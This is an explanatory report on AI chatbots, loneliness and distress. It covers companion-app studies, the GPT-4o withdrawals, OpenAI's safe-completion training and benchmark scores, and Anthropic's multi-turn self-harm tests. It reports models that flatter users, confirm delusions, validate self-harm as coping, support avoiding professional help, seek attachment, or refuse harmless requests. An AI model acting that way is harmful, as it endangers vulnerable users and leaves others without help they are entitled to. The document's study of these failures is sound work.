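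In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

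*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, to an activity that didn't involve AI. It found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health.

Research by De Freitas and colleagues, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review, did find that AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as human interaction did. Results may differ partly because of when researchers measure them. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers ask them right after a conversation, and Kirk and colleagues found a similar improvement in mood that faded over the weeks.

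Four weeks may be too short for real isolation to develop, but the longer studies are observational. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

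*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier social users tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to report lower well-being. The link was weak, with a difference of one standard deviation in use corresponding to about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through this route. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't return, and they may have fared differently.

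Averages may also hide how chatbots affect the people who matter most for this rule. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions. A chatbot's suggestion to call a friend is also least likely to work for these users.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

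None of these studies involved taking away a chatbot that people had used for a year or more. OpenAI did that twice with GPT-4o, the model it had released in May 2024. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), posts about emotional engagement began to rise on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum that month, long before the subject attracted much public attention.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who wrote that they had cried all morning. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*,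 and brought the model back as an option for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often dramatise their feelings in public, so these percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole.

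In late September, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI intended this as a safeguard, but a user who had picked GPT-4o for its warmth could find a different model answering just as they began to talk about something painful.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time giving users 15 days' notice. It also said that newer models offered adjustable warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT already had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025. The figure also understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it mainly for paying users.

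More than 21,000 people signed a petition against OpenAI's decision to remove GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026), and one woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Others tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*), and Eastern Eye reported that some users formed support groups. Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, said he expected some people to grieve but hoped the removal would reduce harm.

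Many users said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two later models. A grading model scored the replies out of ten. Empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Recognition of crises improved from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding unsafe or overreaching advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

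This doesn't prove that users imagined the change. Keeman and Keeman tested a small GPT-5 model outside ChatGPT, and an empathy score may not capture humour, rhythm or a familiar greeting. A user who has spent a year with one model may notice differences that a grader wouldn't.

The protests are good evidence that some people were strongly attached, and their accounts of grief deserve to be taken seriously. But the protests are much weaker evidence of how many people the withdrawals harmed, or how badly, because nobody measured users' well-being before and after. In a mild parallel from Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants' sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, even though they had used the chatbot for less than a month.

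When a developer decides that a model encourages unhealthy attachment, keeping the model exposes more people to it, but removing it suddenly hurts those who are already attached. Lai argues that how a company makes such a change, particularly whether users keep some choice, can matter as much as the result. Longer notice and a period with both the old and new models available would give people time to adjust, though they wouldn't remove the loss.

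### Companion apps, assistants and the incentive to engage

A companion app sells a relationship. Its characters may be friends, mentors or romantic partners, and users often expect the bond to last for months. Keeman and Keeman cite a Harvard Business School study in which about 37% of Replika users called their chatbot a partner. Using OpenAI's sample reply every time a user expressed affection would undermine what such an app sells. The company also has a financial reason to avoid that reply, because a user who makes new friends may cancel their subscription.

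People also become attached to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which are meant for other uses. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of this use involved general-purpose chatbots, and only a small part involved dedicated companion apps. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 companion-app users a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users saw it much as they saw their own companions. These people were already inclined to form such bonds, but the result suggests that calling a product an assistant does little to prevent attachment.

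Companies that make assistants also benefit from engagement. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue jumped 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. The model also brought new abilities, so this doesn't show that people were paying for warmth. And lawsuits and bad publicity can outweigh the value of a small group of loyal users. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite its devoted following, at a time when several wrongful death suits named the model.

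A company can also unintentionally produce a model that users become attached to. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings would have favoured the warm versions by much more on the first day than on the last. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was moderately warm, fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment in the experiment, where extreme warmth put people off.

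### Should a chatbot discourage attachment in adults?

OpenAI treats some attachment as a risk to reduce. It listed lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among GPT-5's safety improvements. Many of the #keep4o protesters saw this attitude as condescending. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, in a post that Lai quotes, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate. OpenAI has accepted part of the complaint. In the January 2026 announcement, it promised fewer preachy replies and endorsed the principle of "treating adults like adults".

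Those who favour discouragement can point to the split between liking and wanting. If people keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less and less, their choice to return is weak evidence that it helps them. The developer has also shaped that choice by deciding how warm the chatbot should be. Li's students benefited from texting a stranger, so people may lose a real benefit when a chatbot replaces even undemanding human contact.

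But adults are free to keep many habits that don't improve their well-being, and the trials haven't found that warm chatbots measurably harm the average user. Some people also have no easy alternative to a chatbot. Li's team gave each student in the texting group a partner who was expecting to hear from them. A chatbot that tells a housebound widower he deserves human connection doesn't give him such a partner, and he may conclude that even the chatbot wants to be rid of him.

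The two sides are partly arguing about different things. One is what the chatbot does to create attachment, such as claiming to miss users, making them feel guilty for leaving or disparaging their friends. Forbidding this barely limits an adult's freedom, because users can still value the conversations as much as they like. The other is how the chatbot responds when users express affection unprompted. Correcting them each time is harder to defend, particularly when nothing suggests that the attachment is harming them.

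A rule based on this distinction would hold the chatbot to strict standards of conduct with every user, but have it actively encourage users to seek out other people only when they show signs of isolation or neglected obligations. The nurse on the night shift would get a warm reply and no lecture. The other woman would get the same warmth, but if she mentioned the unanswered messages, the chatbot would ask about them and perhaps offer to help her answer one. If she never mentioned them, it would probably treat her like the nurse, though occasionally asking about the rest of her life would give it a better chance of finding out about them.

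## Training the model to follow the rules

Developers can get a chatbot to follow a written rule, such as one against confirming delusions, through training or through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of its training method. The method keeps the usual two stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but changes what the model learns in each.

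### Learning from examples written with the policy in view

The fine-tuning stage builds on an earlier method called deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), developers had previously used their safety policies only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the policy and practises reasoning about it.

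Yuan and colleagues kept this approach for safe-completion training. They assign every prompt to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification of what makes a reply safe or unsafe. They then produce each training example as follows:

1. They add the specification to the user's prompt, along with an instruction to consult it before answering.
2. A reasoning model works through the rules and writes an answer.
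3. A second reasoning model, which also has the specification, judges the answer. The researchers discard unsafe ones.
4. They remove the specification, leaving the user's original prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. They train the new model to produce that chain of thought and answer from the prompt alone.

The final example omits the specification, but its chain of thought still refers to it, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rules unaided. In one example from the paper, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag without anyone stopping them. In its chain of thought, the model notes that the policy disallows actionable advice on theft. It then declines to help, explains that hiding goods and leaving without paying is illegal in most places, and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

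In deliberative alignment, the added instruction told the model to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues replaced this choice with three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model fully answers a harmless question.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** the model courteously declines a request that it can't safely meet even in part, and offers a brief reason and constructive alternatives.

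"Safe completion" is the name of the middle mode here, although the paper also uses it for the method as a whole.

Most requests about suicide fit one of these modes. A student who asks how crisis lines work should get a direct answer. A novelist writing about a character's suicide attempt should get a safe completion, and a user who wants a goodbye letter should get a refusal with redirection. A message from a user who says they haven't slept for two nights and feel invincible is harder to place, because the modes depend on how much of a request the model can fulfil and the message contains no request.

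OpenAI considers it a major advantage that deliberative alignment needs no human-written answers. With a policy and a supply of prompts, the company can generate as many examples as it likes. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi objected that the model judges its own outputs during training and human evaluators check the results only afterwards, so any mistake in the initial set-up could become entrenched. thezvi is mainly concerned with much more capable future systems, and accepts that the method works well for everyday safety problems. The objection still matters for users in distress, because if the judging model rates a piece of comforting advice as harmless when clinicians know it isn't, the filter will keep letting that advice through.

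### Rewarding safety and helpfulness together

During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to safety-related prompts, and two reward models each score every reply from 0 to 1.

The safety score, *s*, is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Minor and borderline violations fall in between. The helpfulness score, *h*, covers both direct help (doing what the user asked) and indirect help (useful alternatives or a reasoned refusal). A reply that does well on either kind gets a high *h*. The final reward is the product of the two scores:

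*r* = *h* × *s*

The table gives invented scores for four possible replies to a suicidal user who asks for dangerous information, with the sum of the scores for comparison.

| Reply | *h* | *s* | *h* × *s* | *h* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with the dangerous information | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Borderline answer that gives part of the information | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
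| Supportive reply that withholds the dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The supportive reply scores highest under both formulas, but the sum gives the harmful answer 0.9, close to the bare refusal's 1.1. The sum would also reward the model for making a harmful answer more useful. Even if the answer were as dangerous as possible, with *s* at 0, raising *h* from 0.5 to 0.9 would add 0.4 to the sum but nothing to the product.

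Multiplying the scores also strengthens the incentive to do more than refuse. A bare refusal receives about two-thirds of the supportive reply's reward when the scores are added, but only a seventh when they are multiplied.

The product has a weakness, though, because the borderline answer earns 0.45, more than four times as much as the bare refusal. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 overtakes the bare refusal once its safety score passes 0.11, whereas under the sum it would need more than 0.2. The supportive reply steers the model away from such answers, since they can beat it only with a safety score above about 0.78. The method works only if the model produces supportive replies during training and the helpfulness model scores them highly. It also depends on how strictly the safety model scores partial violations. A developer who thinks that even a hint about method is unacceptable can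 give it a safety score of 0, which removes the reward entirely.

OpenAI had earlier used a weighted sum. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy down into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's values". A grading model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. The researchers multiplied each estimate by a weight and added the total to the helpfulness score. They fitted the weights to sample replies so that better replies would rank above worse ones. With good weights, this avoids the problem in the table. But the penalty for a harmful answer has to be large enough to outweigh its helpfulness score, whereas multiplying by zero always cancels the reward.

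When users asked about self-harm, the policy that Mu and colleagues used in this earlier method already called for more than a bare refusal. The model was to give a "soft refusal", apologising with empathy, acknowledging the user's emotional state and declining to describe methods. Mu and colleagues also found a problem with relying on people's ratings. Some annotators who ranked replies to requests about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions. Correcting such a preference can mean collecting or relabelling a lot of data, whereas researchers who use written rules can change the rule.

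### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, pre-training data and later training, except that one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. The production models are closer to what people use, but they differ in many other ways, so only the controlled pair can isolate the effect of the safety training.

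Each model answered the roughly 9,000 ChatGPT prompts four times. A grading model labeled each reply safe or unsafe under the relevant policy and rated the safe replies from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. It also labeled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and had little effect on safety for benign or malicious prompts overall. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the additional failures were probably minor. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones, mainly because the model gave explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

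Yuan and colleagues checked the grading model by having people compare replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers assessed each pair of replies without knowing which model wrote which reply. They didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they judged for themselves whether a reply could enable harm. The table shows the share of replies they rated safe and the share of comparisons each model won on helpfulness. The remaining comparisons were ties.

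| Model | Training | Rated safe | Won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled model | Refusal | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled model | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | Refusal | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The method most clearly improves helpfulness. Safety improved only slightly in the controlled pair, where the average rating rose from 2.51 to 2.57 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the production pair, some of the gain in helpfulness may come from looser rules. Under OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour, models had to refuse anything that looked too much like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy allows general information unless the reply would make it materially easier to cause harm. For instance, a model can now describe common car theft methods in broad terms.

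Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. In the controlled pair, the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the model with safe-completion training, and GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. In a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, a grading model judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

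A model that decides only whether to comply may reveal everything when it misreads a request, while one that has learned to leave out dangerous detail will probably reveal less. That would help when a suicidal user hides their intent, but it offers less protection when the harm comes from the model agreeing with the user.

### Why the evidence for distress is indirect

The researchers' appendix divides the test prompts into four categories: 67% concern illicit behaviour, 14% hate, 10% sensitive information and 9% erotic content. No category covers self-harm, psychosis or emotional reliance.

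The test's measures would also be a poor fit for conversations with people in distress. Someone who asks how to hurt themselves isn't malicious in the ordinary sense, but calling the request benign would be dangerous. The helpfulness scale measures progress towards what the user asked for, so a reply that only teaches the user about safety or improves their well-being gets 2 out of 4. For a person in crisis, improving their well-being may be the most helpful thing a reply can do. The training reward suits these cases better, because a reply can score highly for indirect helpfulness alone.

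All the models in the experiments were reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues state that OpenAI also used safe-completion training in GPT-5's chat models, and clinicians assessed a chat model for the October 2025 update. The results may be similar for chat models, but the published comparison doesn't show whether they are.

Safe-completion training also has less room to improve responses about self-harm than responses on many other topics. Much of the gain in the experiments came from replacing bare refusals, but OpenAI had already been asking its models for years to respond to suicidal users with empathy.

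In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It also mentioned safe completions as one of GPT-5's new features, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to any single change.

The October update provides better evidence that the general method wasn't enough. The August version of GPT-5 already had safe-completion training, but by OpenAI's automated grading it complied with the company's taxonomies in only 27% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% after the update. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to go wrong, so the 27% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, though it still shows that the update had a lot to fix.

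One likely reason is that the reward can enforce only the rules the safety model applies. If its policy doesn't cover unfounded beliefs, a reply that warmly confirms one could get a safety score of 1 and a high helpfulness score. The formula would then train the chatbot to flatter users more persuasively. For people in distress, the quality of the policy therefore matters at least as much as whether the two scores are added or multiplied.

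### Scoring one reply when the harm takes months

Both reward models score the assistant's final reply to a prompt. The prompt may include earlier messages, so the score can depend on them, but it doesn't depend on what the user does next or how later conversations go.

This works reasonably well for dangerous information, because most of the harm is in the reply that reveals it. It works less well for emotional reliance. Suppose the woman who has stopped answering her friends' messages talks to the chatbot for 60 nights. Each night, a warm reply might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. A reply that also asks about her friends might be just as safe but score 0.8 for helpfulness because it feels slightly intrusive. Training would favour the warm reply every time, yet 60 nights without a question about her friends could be much worse for her than a few mildly unwelcome questions.

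The developer could lower the safety score of the warm reply, but the nurse on the night shift may send identical messages, so the model would also learn to be colder with her.

This kind of reward does suit some rules about reliance. A grader can spot manipulative conduct, such as claiming to miss a user, in a single reply and give that reply a low safety score. So the method is better at preventing the chatbot from encouraging attachment than at teaching it when to encourage a user to spend time with other people.

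Developers could score whole conversations instead. They could then reward an occasional question about the user's life without requiring one every night. But they would have to work out which of the many replies raised or lowered the score, and a transcript still wouldn't show whether the woman had seen her friends.

The helpfulness score poses a further risk. Yuan and colleagues don't describe whose judgements they used to train their helpfulness model. If they used people's ratings of single replies, the model could give high scores to the kind of warmth whose appeal faded over the weeks in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

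The focus on single replies might also help explain why OpenAI's safeguards weakened in long conversations. If most training examples are short, the model gets little practice at replying to someone's two-hundredth message. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the length of the conversations it trains on.

### What the companies added for distress

For the October 2025 update, clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts. This was a significant change from deliberative alignment, in which models write all the answers and other models check them. OpenAI hasn't explained exactly how it used the clinicians' replies. It could have trained the model to imitate them or used them as a standard for grading the model's replies. Either would add judgement from outside the models, which critics suggest deliberative alignment lacks.

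Clinicians have limited time, and nobody can write an ideal reply for every form of distress. The replies they do write are probably most useful for difficult cases where a sensible-sounding answer can be wrong, such as deciding how firmly to contradict a frightened person. The model then has to apply what it learns to conversations that no clinician has seen.

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, using human preference data, in which people give feedback on how Claude should act, and data Anthropic generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations. Anthropic hasn't published a reward formula, so outsiders can't see how the training balances warmth against caution.

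Haiku 4.5's training made it push back more, sometimes too much, and Anthropic then reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. The company thinks this probably explains why Opus 4.5 was worse at changing course when a conversation had already become sycophantic. Training a model to contradict people less can make it more pleasant for most users but less safe for someone with a delusion.

OpenAI's next major change, a May 2026 update, lets earlier signs of distress affect how ChatGPT treats a later request. OpenAI describes this as an extension of safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and responds cautiously where it can. The company also trained the model to use the safety notes about earlier conversations carefully.

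This deals with part of the problem of judging one reply at a time, but the update doesn't cover emotional reliance. The history helps the model recognise when the latest message shows an acute danger of suicide or self-harm, but a user may become emotionally reliant without ever sending a message that shows acute danger.

OpenAI's safety reports from 2026 add little about how it trains models for these situations. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to notice faint signs of danger in long, serious conversations and trained it to handle emergencies such as self-harm safely. The card doesn't describe the reward, the examples or the clinicians' part in the training. The published material therefore doesn't show how much of OpenAI's progress came from safe-completion training and how much came from better policies or clinicians' replies.

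### Training compared with instructions

Anthropic also guides Claude through the system prompt on Claude.ai, its consumer product. The company publishes this prompt, which includes advice on sensitive conversations. Developers who build products on Claude through its programming interface (API) have to supply their own instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a case in which the prompt made a large difference. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to the public and has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while only a small group of vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

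To test how models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic had a Claude model play the user over a series of messages. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table shows the pass rates, with Anthropic's margins of error in brackets. The Mythos models have no score with the Claude.ai prompt because they aren't available on Claude.ai.

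| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | – |

Without the prompt, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The margins of error overlap, so the scores alone don't prove a decline. But Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and judged the newer model's handling of the subject to be mixed and slightly weaker overall.

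Most noticeably, the model more often suggested substitute behaviours to people who wanted to hurt themselves. Clinicians disagree about this advice, and Anthropic says research hasn't shown that it reduces the urge. The model was also more likely to introduce a diagnostic label, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. It still sometimes agreed that self-harm was an effective way to cope and sometimes supported a user's decision to avoid professional help, both at rates similar to before.

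The new model, Mythos 5, was better than Mythos Preview in one respect. When users said things like "nothing will change", Mythos Preview sometimes agreed too readily, while Mythos 5 more reliably acknowledged how they felt without accepting that their situation was hopeless.

The regression did not appear in single-message tests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave a harmless reply to 99.34% of single messages that might indicate risk, yet it failed in about four out of ten longer conversations. Many of the problems the reviewers found could come across as kind, and they would be easy to miss in a reply that also expresses concern and refers the user to a helpline.

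Before release, Anthropic updated the Claude.ai prompt to address each of these behaviours. Fable 5 then became less likely to suggest substitutes or introduce diagnoses. The update only partly corrected the model's support for avoiding professional help, and it had less effect on the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way to cope. In its summary, Anthropic describes the issues as "largely dealt with" by the prompt changes and promises to work on them when training future models.

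That is a fair description for people who use Claude.ai, where the pass rate reached 96%, though the model also refused slightly more harmless requests. It is less reassuring for people who confide in another company's app. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards, but without them, users get a model that behaves more like the one that scored 58%. A developer building a study aid, for example, may not expect anyone to mention suicide and may never write instructions for it.

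Prompts are easier to update than models when facts change. Anthropic found that its model might still recommend an eating disorder helpline that had closed. The company can correct this on Claude.ai the day it discovers the error by naming a different helpline in the prompt, whereas retraining a model every time a phone number changes would be impractical.

The two approaches can work together. Deliberative alignment has a model answer with written instructions in view, then trains a model to give the same answers without them. A developer could do the same with a successful system prompt. With Fable 5, this would probably reduce the unwanted substitutes and diagnoses, because the prompted model already avoids them more often. It would do less to stop the model from validating self-harm as a way to cope, because the prompted model still does that and the training data would include those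 answers. To correct this, developers would need a judge that reliably catches the mistake, or better replies written by people who know why it is wrong.

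## Testing replies to single messages and prepared conversations

The simplest way to test whether a trained model follows its developer's rules for distress is to give it a difficult message, or a difficult conversation up to a certain point, and grade its next reply. OpenAI calls its set of such tests the Production Benchmarks. They are the source of the company's best-known figures on psychosis and emotional reliance, including the rise from 27% to 92% after the October 2025 update.

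### How OpenAI builds the test

OpenAI published the first scores for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The test has four steps:

1. OpenAI chooses hard cases. It models the conversations on difficult examples from real use, and picks situations that its existing models were not yet handling well.
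2. It fixes the earlier messages, including the chatbot's side. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the conversations about distress are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models.
3. The model under test writes the next reply.
4. A grading model checks that reply against the relevant policy. The score is the share of replies that contain nothing the policy disallows.

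Suppose a user who hasn't slept for two nights has sent forty messages explaining a business idea, and an older model has called it brilliant in every reply. The user now writes that they will put all their savings into it tonight. The model under test has to answer that message as if it had written the forty earlier replies itself.

Because everything before the reply is fixed, OpenAI can give several models the same conversations and compare them case by case. For its 2026 model GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test. The test leaves out conversations that both models passed or both failed, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would explain. If only the old model failed in four conversations and only the new one failed in six, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time, so the result would not be evidence of a decline. For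 a split of one to ten, that figure would be about 1%.

The fixed messages also limit the test. A better model might have questioned the business idea at the third message, and the conversation would never have reached this point. The test also doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the reply, so developers and outside groups such as Transluce run tests with simulated users as well.

### What a pass leaves out

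A pass means only that the reply broke no rule, so a polite refusal that gives the user no help can still pass.

The Production Benchmarks score also counts every failed reply equally, whether it makes a slightly flattering remark or firmly endorses a delusion, so two models with the same score could differ a lot in how much harm they do. In safe-completion training, by contrast, a reply with a minor violation can earn part of the safety score.

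OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public benchmark that assesses whether replies are helpful as well as safe. The company developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI argues that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark is meant to cover a wider range of conversations, and OpenAI mentions everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else as typical reasons for turning to AI. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October safety report on two smaller models, lists the benchmark separately from the test with challenging prompts. This is sensible because a high average for helpfulness could hide a few dangerous replies.

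Longer answers can score higher on helpfulness because they have more chances to satisfy a list of criteria. To counter this, HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters. Brevity can still lower a model's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol's answers on the main version of the test averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for its predecessor, and that the adjusted score fell from 57.0 to 53.2. Someone in a panic may be better off with the shorter reply, so a test of crisis conversations shouldn't reward completeness for its own sake.

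### The scores from late 2025

The October addendum gave these scores for the two versions of GPT-5 Instant, where 1 would mean that every reply was within policy:

| Test | August version | October version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | +0.469 |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 | +0.653 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | +0.059 |
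| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +0.085 |

The share of replies that broke the policy fell from 49% to 2% on emotional reliance and from 73% to 7% on mental health. Replies about self-harm started out better and improved less. OpenAI had no separate tests for emotional reliance or mental health when it released the August version, and it ran the new tests on that version afterwards.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and published another table. It also included the Thinking models, which reason at more length before they answer.

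| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.466 | 0.684 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.959 | 0.958 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.979 | 0.950 |

GPT-5.1 Instant lost some of the October update's gains. Failures on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5% of replies, almost four times as many, and failures on mental health doubled. OpenAI called the regressions slight, which is accurate in percentage points. OpenAI had made the new model more conversational, which may have contributed to the result on reliance, but it didn't test that explanation. Early measurements from live use also suggested worse results on reliance but slightly better results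 on mental health, both with low confidence.

GPT-5 Thinking's score of 0.466 is more surprising. This model did better than every Instant model on both self-harm tests, yet it broke the mental health policy in more than half of the hard cases. The October update was for the default model, and GPT-5 Thinking apparently didn't get the same benefit. A model that can reason about rules evidently still needs training on the right ones.

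This matters when ChatGPT switches a sensitive conversation to a different model. GPT-5 Thinking would have been the obvious choice in late 2025 based on the self-harm scores alone. But the October version of GPT-5 Instant would probably have been much safer for someone who believed that newscasters were speaking to them.

### One model with two scores

The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in October and 0.688 in November. The test evidently changed between those months, since OpenAI dated the model 15 August in both tables and nothing in either document suggests that the model had changed.

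OpenAI didn't explain the difference, although it had warned in October that the new tests might change. It may have added or removed conversations, changed the grading model or revised the policy the grader applied. Scores also vary somewhat because models word their replies differently each time, but that alone would rarely shift a score by 18 points unless the test was very small.

Between the October and November tables, the August model's score rose on reliance and fell slightly on mental health, so no simple correction would make the tables match. Comparing its October reliance score with GPT-5.1 Instant's November score gives a gain of 44 points, but the gain within the November table is 26 points.

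Comparing the two versions within each table is more informative. On emotional reliance, the October update removed about 95% of the failures in both tables. On mental health, it removed 90% in one and 93% in the other. These improvements appeared in both tests, which is good evidence that they were real. On self-harm intent, the improvement was 6 points in October but zero in November, when both versions scored 0.893.

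The news site The Decoder gave a third figure for suicide, reporting from OpenAI's announcement that compliance in suicide-related conversations had risen from 77% to 91%. The Decoder's figures for psychosis and emotional dependence match the addendum's, but neither of the addendum's self-harm tests started at 77%. By OpenAI's own figures, the October update therefore improved responses to suicidal users by 14 points, 6 points or not at all, depending on which figure is used.

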